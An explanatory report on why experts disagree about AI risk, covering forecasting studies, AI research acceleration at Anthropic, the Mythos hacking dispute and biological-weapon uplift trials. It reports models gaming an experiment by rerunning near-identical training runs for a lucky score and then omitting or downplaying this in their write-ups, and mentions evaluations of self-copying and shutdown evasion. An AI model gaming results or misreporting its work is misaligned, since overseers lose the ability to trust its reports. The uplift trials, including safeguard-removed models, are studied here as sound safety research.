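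The table shows how the median member of each group expected to respond to some possible events before 2030. Alignment researchers work on preventing misalignment. Each figure is a separate median, so the forecasts in a row do not average out exactly as one person's would.

| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: chance of the event | Sceptics: risk if it happens / if not | Worried: chance of the event | Worried: risk if it happens / if not |
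|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that models can copy themselves, gain resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 1% / 0.1% | 25% | 25% / 23% |
| AI causes two disasters of growing size | 0.25% | 1.3% / 0.1% | 5% | 17% / 23% |
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction risk at 5% or more | 5% | 1% / 0.02% | 30% | 28% / 17% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% | 20% | 6% / 32% |
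| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 0.1% / 0.1% | 5% | 2% / 24% |
| The US economy grows by at least 4% a year on average | 10% | 0.1% / 0.1% | 25% | 25% / 25% |

Sceptics said demonstrations would shift their views, while theoretical arguments mostly did not. One of them, Blake, told an opponent that "whenever theory hits reality, reality usually overwhelms theory". Another distrusted thought experiments after discussing many of them at college. If evaluators found the three dangerous abilities, the median sceptic's forecast would rise tenfold, but only to 1%. The sceptics gave such a finding only a 1% chance.

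Most of the expected agreement therefore comes from the chance that evaluators find nothing. Several more years without these abilities would somewhat reassure the worried group and leave the sceptics' views unchanged. Evidence that a model had the abilities would be harder to interpret. Some worried experts said it would alarm them because it would mean dangerous AI was closer. Others said it would reassure them because evaluators would have caught the problem in time and governments might respond. One sceptic, James, pointed out that a model might have the three abilities only barely, and that having them would not make it harm anyone.

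The two groups' best cruxes hardly overlapped. The worried experts wanted to know about progress in alignment and about war between major powers, which they thought would greatly raise the risk. The sceptics were more interested in whether technologies that could kill everyone would exist, and whether an AI would interfere in an election or seek power so openly that its developers shut it down. Research that answered one group's questions would often not change the other's forecasts. For example, a theoretical solution to alignment would lower the median worried expert's forecast from about 25% to 2% but leave the median sceptic's unchanged.

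Among questions resolving by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The worried experts would update a little if superforecasters became more concerned, but the median sceptic would not update if alignment researchers changed their minds. The question about alignment researchers was the most divisive in the project because its most likely answer, that they would not halve their risk estimates, would make the worried experts more worried. Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that participants would take a trusted person's change of mind as a sign that convincing evidence had appeared, rather than simply defer to their peers.

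Economic growth and many advances in AI capabilities, which people often discuss as signs of danger, were weak cruxes. The sceptics put the chance that AI would solve one of several famous mathematics problems by 2030 at 20%, while the worried experts put it at 10%, but learning the answer would not have changed either group's estimate of the risk much. A developer who expects rapid progress may therefore still doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe.

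In all these figures, participants were predicting their own future reactions, and some of the predictions were fragile. After ten minutes' thought, the median worried expert said that two growing AI disasters would raise the risk to 37%. After an hour on a near-identical question, the median answer was 17%, lower than if the disasters never happened, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Worried experts also tended to say that new AI policies would barely affect their forecasts, but several then cut those forecasts because policymakers had started paying attention. Participants made these predictions in the GPT-4 era, so they might now give quite different odds for many of these events.

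### Four explanations for the gap

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement. The first was that the groups had not engaged enough or did not understand each other. If so, the dispute would be partly factual, since each side would lack information that the other could supply. But in a final survey, each side's list of the other's best arguments was similar to the other's own list. The sceptics, for example, correctly described instrumental convergence, the claim that AIs with many different goals would all seek resources and self-preservation. Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence against the explanation in one place and strong evidence in another. Moderate seems fairer, because people can summarise an argument without fully grasping it, and some participants complained that the other side had misunderstood them.

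The second explanation was that the two groups had different expectations about the years to 2030. These are also factual disagreements that time will settle, but no single question accounted for more than about 5% to 10% of the gap. Several answers together might close more of it, but the researchers did not ask how participants would respond to combinations of events, so the size of that effect is unknown.

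Under the conservation rule, the sceptics' low starting point also limited how far any question could be expected to move their forecasts. One sceptic, who started at one in a hundred million, rediscovered the rule during the project. This participant guessed that there was a 50% chance of changing that forecast within seven years, almost certainly upwards, then realised that it must already be too low and raised it tenfold. The participant later raised it tenfold again, "with frankly very little in the way of logic".

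The evidence was much stronger for the third explanation, that the groups expected different things over the longer term. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work, but they disagreed about what would follow. The median worried expert expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045. The median sceptic said 2450, and three of the eleven sceptics said never. Sceptics expected some tasks to keep needing people, robotics to progress slowly and businesses to take a long time to adopt new systems. They also gave a 20% chance that society would develop AI this capable by 2100 but not deploy it widely, compared with 4% among the worried experts.

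The two groups nearly agreed on the chance that AI would cause severe harm within a thousand years, but they differed on when it might happen. The sceptics put the chance at 30% and the worried experts at 40%. Severe harm meant extinction, the loss of half the population or very low human wellbeing.

| Period | Sceptics | Worried experts |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
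| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |

This agreement helps little with today's decisions. Waiting to learn more makes sense for someone who expects most of the danger after 2200, but not for someone who expects it this century. Nobody can observe who is right before acting, so in practice the two groups disagree about priors.

The fourth explanation was a difference in worldview, which suggests that the groups had different priors and standards of proof. Sceptics noted that the world usually changes slowly, and thought that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out. Worried experts noted that humans have driven many species to extinction, and thought that humanity would survive only if many things went right. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone or that people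 would survive alongside something much cleverer than themselves. They therefore also disagreed about which side had to supply the proof.

The project could not show much about values, because participants estimated how probable a catastrophe was, not what they would sacrifice to prevent one. A few comments suggest that some participants might have agreed on policy despite disagreeing about the probability. One sceptic saw no reason to respond differently to a 1% and a 25% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity, since both were "too damn high".

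### Two other ways of studying the disagreement

A survey by Field (2025), *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, supports a version of the first explanation. Field asked 111 AI experts about their beliefs and how well they knew ideas from safety research. Of the experts, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Those less familiar with it were more likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research.

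The correlation is weak, however, at −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. Causation may also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. Safety researchers made up 9% of the sample and were much more worried and much better informed than everyone else, which could produce much of the correlation. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied.

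Field also gave participants one of four short readings, including a warning by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and a news article that did not mention catastrophe. None of the readings had a statistically significant effect on their beliefs. A few minutes of reading is a weak test, but the sceptics' median forecast in the 2023 debate rose by only 0.02 percentage points after 80 hours. But most of those sceptics were professional-grade forecasters, so AI engineers who learned the same material might respond differently.

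In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to break down into premises the arguments about AI risk that guests made on the Lex Fridman Podcast between 2018 and early 2026. The models sorted each premise into one of five types: definitions, current facts, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, and value judgements. The researchers then paired optimists with pessimists and looked for the premises on which each pair fundamentally disagreed.

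On existential risk, 40% of these root disagreements were about cause and effect, 26% about forecasts and 11% about value judgements. Current facts accounted for 19%, though they made up 39% of the premises. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks advanced AI is uncontrollable, both treat extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

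All three studies find a similar question near the centre of the dispute, namely whether people will be able to control future AI systems. Many sceptics in the debate expected AI to remain a tool, or at least to stay under human control, while worried experts expected capable systems to develop dangerous goals. Field's respondents fell into two clusters, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. In the podcasts, optimists tended to describe AI as something engineers design, and pessimists as something whose abilities emerge in ways nobody foresees. People on both sides can accept every current test result and still disagree, because the systems in question do not exist yet.

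Koçak and colleagues also cite the 2023 debate as independent evidence that the dispute is not mainly moral. The debate is weaker support than they suggest, because people debating a probability have little reason to bring up their values. In their own data, values matter more on other topics. When guests discussed AI companions, about a third of the disagreements were value judgements, although the sample was too small to be sure that value judgements made up a larger share of the disagreements than of the premises. In a comparison of Sam Altman with the investor Ray Dalio, both accept that AI will eliminate jobs. They disagree about whether the gains will spread without government action, which evidence could help settle. They also disagree about whether a change that benefits people on average still calls for urgent action to help those it harms.

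## How fast AI capabilities are growing

The speed of AI progress is easier to measure than most of what developers disagree about. A forecaster can predict the score a model will reach by a given date, and anyone can check the prediction once that date arrives. If shared evidence can produce agreement on any part of the dispute, it should do so on this one.

### Forecasts that came due

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that put 172 questions to 169 specialists and superforecasters. By 2025 the answers to 38 of the questions were known. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to what happened, using figures from the Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

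| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The specialists gave each outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Each result therefore favours the specialists' view of AI progress by a likelihood ratio of two to four. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65, but this overstates the evidence because all four results came from the same improvement in language models.

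The specialists lost their lead on other subjects, so the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Both expected green technology to advance faster than it did, and the specialists were further off on the price of green hydrogen and the amount of carbon dioxide captured from the air. Individuals in both groups were also no more accurate than a formula that extended existing trends.

The institute then compared forecasters' short-run accuracy with their estimates of various risks by 2100, and the correlations were all close to zero. So neither a worried specialist's good record on benchmarks nor a sceptical superforecaster's good record on other subjects is a reason to trust their extinction forecast. The check is fairly weak, since many of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI, and it could have missed a modest link. More questions come due in 2030, including whether the philosopher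 Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and specialists 9%.

Experts and superforecasters have since raised their forecasts on average, and the two groups have moved closer together. In a separate project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. In mid-2025, and again in April and May 2026, it asked them how much AI would change society by 2040, on a scale where credit cards score 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that, among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. That roughly halved the gap in nine months. Most individuals changed their answers little, though, and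 11% lowered theirs by more than a point.

The 2026 survey also asked when AGI would arrive, defining it as a commercial system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster said 2047. The experts' figures imply an overall chance of about 40% that this agreement comes by 2050.

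Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years, about two decades earlier than the panel does. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, had already found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. Definitions explain some of the difference, because the panel's version of AGI has to be affordable and convince a majority of panellists. Disagreement among the experts accounts for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the rest.

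### AI that does AI research

Past trends will be a poor guide if AI begins to speed up its own development. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do much of the work of building better AI systems, and each generation could help produce the next one sooner. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company hands a growing share of AI development to its models, but that no system can yet design its own successor without people.

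The best-known measure of progress towards this is METR's time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an AI agent's time horizon as the time a human expert needs for tasks that the agent should complete with a given reliability. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed at about half of the software tasks that take an expert two hours.

Time horizons have grown exponentially, but the estimated rate depends on which tasks METR uses. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) changed the set of tasks, and the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. This raises the implied growth over a year from roughly tenfold to seventeenfold.

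This measure has also risen faster than forecasters expected. When the institute's 2026 survey opened in April, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert and superforecaster both expected about 3.5 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed in May, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR employee revised a forecast for 2026 upwards within months, and said METR might struggle to write tasks long enough to measure the best agents.

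Outside analysts have tested how reliable the chart is. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. People who accept the trend can still disagree about what a given horizon means.

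Models do far worse when a task requires an original idea. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI. The group chose a recent paper in which human researchers had invented a way for a model to learn from its own earlier mistakes. It then gave two models that had never seen the paper, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours of AI chip time each, cut off their internet access, and told them to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one.

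GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for how slowly its method ran, apparently by copying older techniques. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would eventually give them a better score. Fable 5 mentioned this only in passing in its write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol omitted it. Newer models that had probably seen the paper during training still didn't match its result. The experiment used only one paper, so another might have given a different result. Owen and Bye add that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

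Figures from inside Anthropic seem to contradict this. METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks up to late October 2026, interviewing its researchers and studying unpublished data. METR published its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the main ones. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

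METR's central estimate of Anthropic's acceleration is 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, based on an index that combines many benchmarks. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. When it included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. The difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

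If AI has doubled overall progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as productive. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the reasoning. She is employed by METR but took no part in the assessment. Models improve because developers use more computing power and because researchers discover how to use it better. Suppose each of these used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If total progress doubles from two units to four, and computing power still contributes one, discoveries must now contribute three. Discoveries depend in turn on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, then

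rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments).

Tripling the rate of discovery with the same computing power takes nine times as much labour. Cotra's range is about four to nine times, but she settles on roughly ten because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally report that AI makes them about twelve times as productive.

The match between ten and twelve offers limited reassurance, because Cotra's figure depends on the assumption that labour and computing power matter equally, and people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) concluded that a survey of the company's staff gave little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample and how Anthropic had framed the questions.

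Internal figures from other companies look less dramatic. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

### Why the measurements differ

Much of the conflict between these results comes from differences in what they measure. Developers can train models by trial and error on coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers, and most benchmarks also use tasks that a computer can check. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* criticizes benchmarks presented as tests of research ability for relying on such tasks. Research also involves choosing a direction, and nobody can quickly check whether that choice was good.

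METR's latest results fit this explanation. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's tests. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Epoch AI found a similar gap when it gave six models real tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of employees, although two of them lead its general capability index (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

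AI can also speed up research that it can't do alone. At Anthropic, people can choose the questions and discard bad results while models write code and run experiments. Epoch AI's experiment tested models without that human help. A model that fails that test could still double the pace of a laboratory full of experts, so Owen and Bye's 15% and METR's factor of two can both be right.

People outside the companies are also looking at older models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who sees only public models can argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Data on Anthropic's unreleased models make that argument much harder to believe.

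METR's assessment of Anthropic led many people to expect powerful AI sooner, according to Mowshowitz. He writes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz barely changed his own view because he already expected something similar.

But outsiders can't verify much of the report, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Publishing that evidence might not have ended the argument, since METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

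The uncertainty matters in practice because Anthropic's safety framework sets a threshold at a doubling of progress that AI plausibly caused. In August 2026 the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a private version of the same report, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Cotra thinks that Anthropic has now crossed it. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates, so better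 measurement is unlikely to settle a case this close. Anthropic would have to decide in advance whether to act when a doubling is possible, probable or nearly certain.

### The dispute over Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at hacking for general release. It gave the model only to selected organisations, as part of a programme of more than $100 million to secure important software. Built In's *The Conversation About Claude Mythos Misses a Bigger Risk* reported that some people saw this as posturing before the company sold shares to the public. Others thought the abilities were real but not new. In Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026), a security researcher with early access said that AI had been finding more software flaws than people could deal with "for months if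 not years".

In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and reached different conclusions about Mythos' ability to find software flaws and its ability to exploit them.

To measure how well models exploit flaws, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which sceptics had called its equal, was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The sceptics had a reasonable basis for their comparison, because some of the published scores came from an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, and several of the tests were so easy for both models that they could not reveal a difference. The British institute AISI also tested Mythos Preview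 and found a step up from earlier models, in a field that was already improving rapidly.

The evidence on finding flaws was much less clear. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But companies had also begun to spend far more on looking for them, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. Epoch AI considers curl, which is widely used and heavily audited software, a particularly hard test. Its maintainers had already used other AI tools on it, and Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw. Epoch AI concluded that the model's main advantage in this area was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at identifying which flaws mattered. Both save human time, which can be useful even if the model finds few flaws that others would have missed.

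The review shows that Anthropic did not simply invent the leap. It also shows that informed people drew opposite conclusions from published scores because they were comparing different versions of the model or thinking of different skills. A fair test of how much better Mythos Preview is at finding flaws would give several models the same software and the same budget, but nobody had published one.

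Whether Anthropic was right to restrict the model is a separate question. Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, put the chance of overstatement at 50%, but argued that society's response should depend on how capable the models are and how fast they are improving, rather than on the size of any one jump in capability. On that view, evidence that older models were nearly as good might justify more precautions, while someone else could conclude from it that the restriction is pointless and should be dropped. The review also says little about Anthropic's motives.

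### Agreement about speed and disagreement about risk

Zuckerberg and Amodei both write as if AI will surpass people within years. In an essay on superintelligence, Zuckerberg concludes that as many people as possible should have it, while Amodei wants developers to slow down. Even if they agree about the speed of progress, they still disagree about the danger.

Two executives with competing businesses are weak evidence for a general rule, but the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey also supports it. The institute asked when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability and, separately, whether AI would be good for the United States over the next 20 years.

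| Group | Median date for eight-hour tasks | Share expecting a positive effect |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2028 | 69.8% |
| Experts | 2030 | 57.5% |
| Public | 2037 | 42.0% |

The groups that expected faster progress were also more optimistic about AI's effects. Three groups are too few to establish a pattern, and someone can expect AI to be good for the country overall and still fear a small chance of catastrophe. Even so, the figures fit poorly with the idea that people worry less about AI mainly because they expect it to develop slowly.

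Zuckerberg and Amodei may also agree less than they seem to. Two people can expect superhuman AI in the same year but disagree about whether it will then improve itself tenfold within months or be held back by shortages of computing power and the slow pace of business. Working with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) ran a pilot survey of eight experts and ten superforecasters on what would follow if AI accelerated AI research. METR noted that people still disagreed significantly about what to conclude from measurements of AI's research ability. Some expected automated research to transform the economy, while others doubted that the effects would be so dramatic.

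Evidence about speed still matters a great deal to people who already think fast progress is dangerous, because they use it to judge how little time there is for safety research. Brinsa notes that AI's growing role in building its successors was Amodei's first concern when he called for a slowdown in September. Cotra considers METR's assessment of Anthropic the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years.

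## Whether AI helps people make biological weapons

People who agree about the speed of AI progress can still disagree about what AI will help people do. According to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), every safety framework that frontier developers had published by July 2025 mentioned biological risk. One reason is that an infectious agent could spread far beyond its first victims. Researchers can test part of this fear by measuring uplift, which is how much better a person can do a harmful task with an AI model than with other available tools.

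### How an uplift trial works

An uplift trial resembles a drug trial. Researchers randomly assign some participants to use an AI model and the internet, and the rest to use only the internet. Everyone attempts the same task, and graders usually score the results without knowing who had the model. If chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one between the groups' scores less than 5% of the time, researchers call the difference statistically significant, and the model is probably the reason for it. Small trials often miss real effects, so a result that is not significant does not show that the model makes no difference.

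No researcher can ask people to build a weapon, so every trial uses a substitute. In most trials, participants write a plan or answer questions in writing, which can show whether they have found and understood the right information but not whether they could act on it. In laboratory trials, participants do permitted work that needs similar skills. This tests practical ability, but the researchers provide the equipment and participants don't have to hide their work from the police. A real attacker must also want to kill people, obtain the materials and complete every stage without a mistake that ends the attempt.

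### The trials from 2024 to 2026

Two trials published in January 2024 found little evidence that AI helps people make biological weapons. In one, at the research organisation RAND, twelve teams of three had seven weeks to write a plan for a biological attack. Four teams had only the internet, and eight also had one of two language models from the summer of 2023. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reported that plans made with a model scored 3.30 on a nine-point scale, compared with 3.52 for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. No plan was good enough to work. But one of the models refused many questions, and differences in skill between teams probably mattered more than access to a model. An extra team, expert at getting round models' safeguards, scored highest, but mainly because its members read scientific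 papers.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial of GPT-4 with 50 biology experts and 50 students. The model raised the accuracy of the experts' written answers by an average of 0.88 points on a ten-point scale, and the students' by 0.25. The experts used a version that did not refuse dangerous questions, which may be why they gained more. Neither difference was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons. Researchers usually make this correction because someone who runs many tests will probably find a significant result by luck. OpenAI said in a footnote that the result would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy.

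Anthropic found a much larger effect in its trial of Claude Opus 4, a model it released in May 2025. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. According to the system card, a technical report published with the model, people who had the model with its safeguards removed scored 63% on average and people with only the internet scored 25%, an uplift of 2.53 times. All of the plans still contained critical failures.

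Before judging the result, Anthropic had worked out that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, while an uplift of at least 5 times, or a gain of at least 80 percentage points, would add significant risk. But the control group averaged 25%, so even perfect plans would have produced an uplift of only 4 times and a gain of 75 points. The trial could therefore have indicated acceptable risk, but it could not have reached either of Anthropic's thresholds for significant risk. Anthropic also reported a margin of 13 points on each average. If those margins describe the uncertainty in the averages, the true ratio could plausibly be well below 2 or above 5.

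A plan on paper leaves out the practical skills that many experts consider the main obstacle. Anthropic ran a laboratory pilot in 2024 and found no uplift from AI, but the pilot had only eight participants and the tasks were basic. The group that had only the internet did surprisingly well, so the company suspected that practical skill might be less of a barrier than people thought. It then helped sponsor a much larger trial by Active Site, a research group in Massachusetts.

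Active Site recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked without instruction on five tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus. About half could use the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%).

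The models appeared to help more on other measures. In growing cells, the easiest of the main tasks, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with models also got further through the individual steps of the work. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

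So few people finished that the main result is weak evidence too. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success, so it would miss a doubling 64% of the time. If models made no difference, it would find no significant effect about 95% of the time. By Bayes' rule, someone who had thought these two possibilities equally likely, and learned only that the result was not significant, should still believe there is about a 40% chance that models double the odds.

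*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on biology questions and coding tasks done on a computer. Access to models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, and they often came close to or outperformed human experts. The one exception was a test of longer virology tasks, on which novices with and without models did about equally well.

Amazon's researchers found no such benefit for written attack plans. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) recruited 527 non-experts, 139 of whom worked on biology plans, to test a model before its release. Some planned with the model from the start, some planned without it, and some planned without it and then used it to revise their plans. They counted uplift as material only if a score rose significantly, by at least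 10% of the scale, for both new and revised plans. The biology results did not meet this threshold, but the results for radiological weapons did, so Amazon added safeguards and tested the model again before wider release.

### Why the results conflict

| Trial | Participants | Outcome | Result with a model | Result with internet only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | 12 mixed teams | Written plan, 1 to 9 | 3.30 | 3.52 |
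| OpenAI | 50 experts, 50 students | Written answers, 1 to 10 | 0.88 higher (experts), 0.25 higher (students) | Baseline |
| Anthropic | Groups of 8 to 10 | Written plan | 63% | 25% |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Three core laboratory tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* | Novices | Questions and coding | Over 17% | About 5% |
| Gupta and colleagues | 139 non-experts (biology) | Written plan | No material uplift | Baseline |

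Older models probably explain much of the difference between the 2024 trials' results and Anthropic's. When Anthropic gave people the same kind of planning task with successive models, uplift rose from 1.53 times with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 2.53 times with Opus 4. Model refusals also held back the RAND teams, whereas Anthropic had removed its model's safeguards.

The gap between Anthropic's trial and Active Site's most likely comes from the kind of task. The models' age can't explain it, because Active Site's participants could also use Opus 4. METR (2026) notes that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. But novices in a laboratory may not know what to ask, and they often can't tell when an answer is wrong. On one of Active Site's tasks, models frequently gave incorrect technical details. Participants with models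 ordered their first materials sooner than those without, but were no more likely to order the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube more useful than any single model, perhaps because many laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching.

Amazon's result is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's, since both trials graded plans written by people without specialist training. But Amazon tested a different model, had many more participants and set a stricter test for uplift, and any of these could explain the different results. Running both companies' models through the same trial would show whether the models are the reason.

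There is also a dispute about whether averages are the right measure. In a 2025 RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey used examples of models' answers to argue that existing models could already guide a motivated person towards a biological weapon. This does not contradict a trial in which the average novice gained nothing, because one unusually able person could be enough to cause a disaster. But such examples do not show how often a model's help would be decisive, or what the same person could have done with the internet alone.

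### Acting without proof

Anthropic released Opus 4 with stronger protection even though the evidence that the model was dangerous was weak. The model's uplift was below the company's 2.8 line, and Anthropic had "not yet determined" whether it needed the protection. Anthropic added it because the uplift was close to the line and results on other tests had also worsened. The company's framework required stronger protection unless Anthropic could show that a model was sufficiently far below the danger threshold.

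OpenAI reasoned similarly in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it treated the system as having reached OpenAI's biological threshold and activated the corresponding safeguards.

These precautions had fairly small drawbacks. Anthropic's main precaution was a set of filters that monitor conversations and block a narrow range of dangerous help. The filters use some computing power and occasionally block a legitimate researcher, but the company could still sell the model. Under the *c*/*H* rule, a precaution with small drawbacks can be worth taking even when the danger is improbable. A developer that lets people download a model cannot rely on such filters, because users can run the model without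 them. To guard against the same danger, that developer might have to withhold the model altogether.

Mark Zuckerberg applies a different standard in Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone* (10 August 2026). He would adjust Meta's strategy "if we begin to see harmful examples emerge". He argues for humility about biological risk because there are few precedents for judging how likely it is. People have been able to make harmful compounds for decades, he says, and this has rarely become a serious problem. In the meantime, he wants developers to keep reducing biological risks in their models, and governments to control physical materials and speed up the approval of new treatments.

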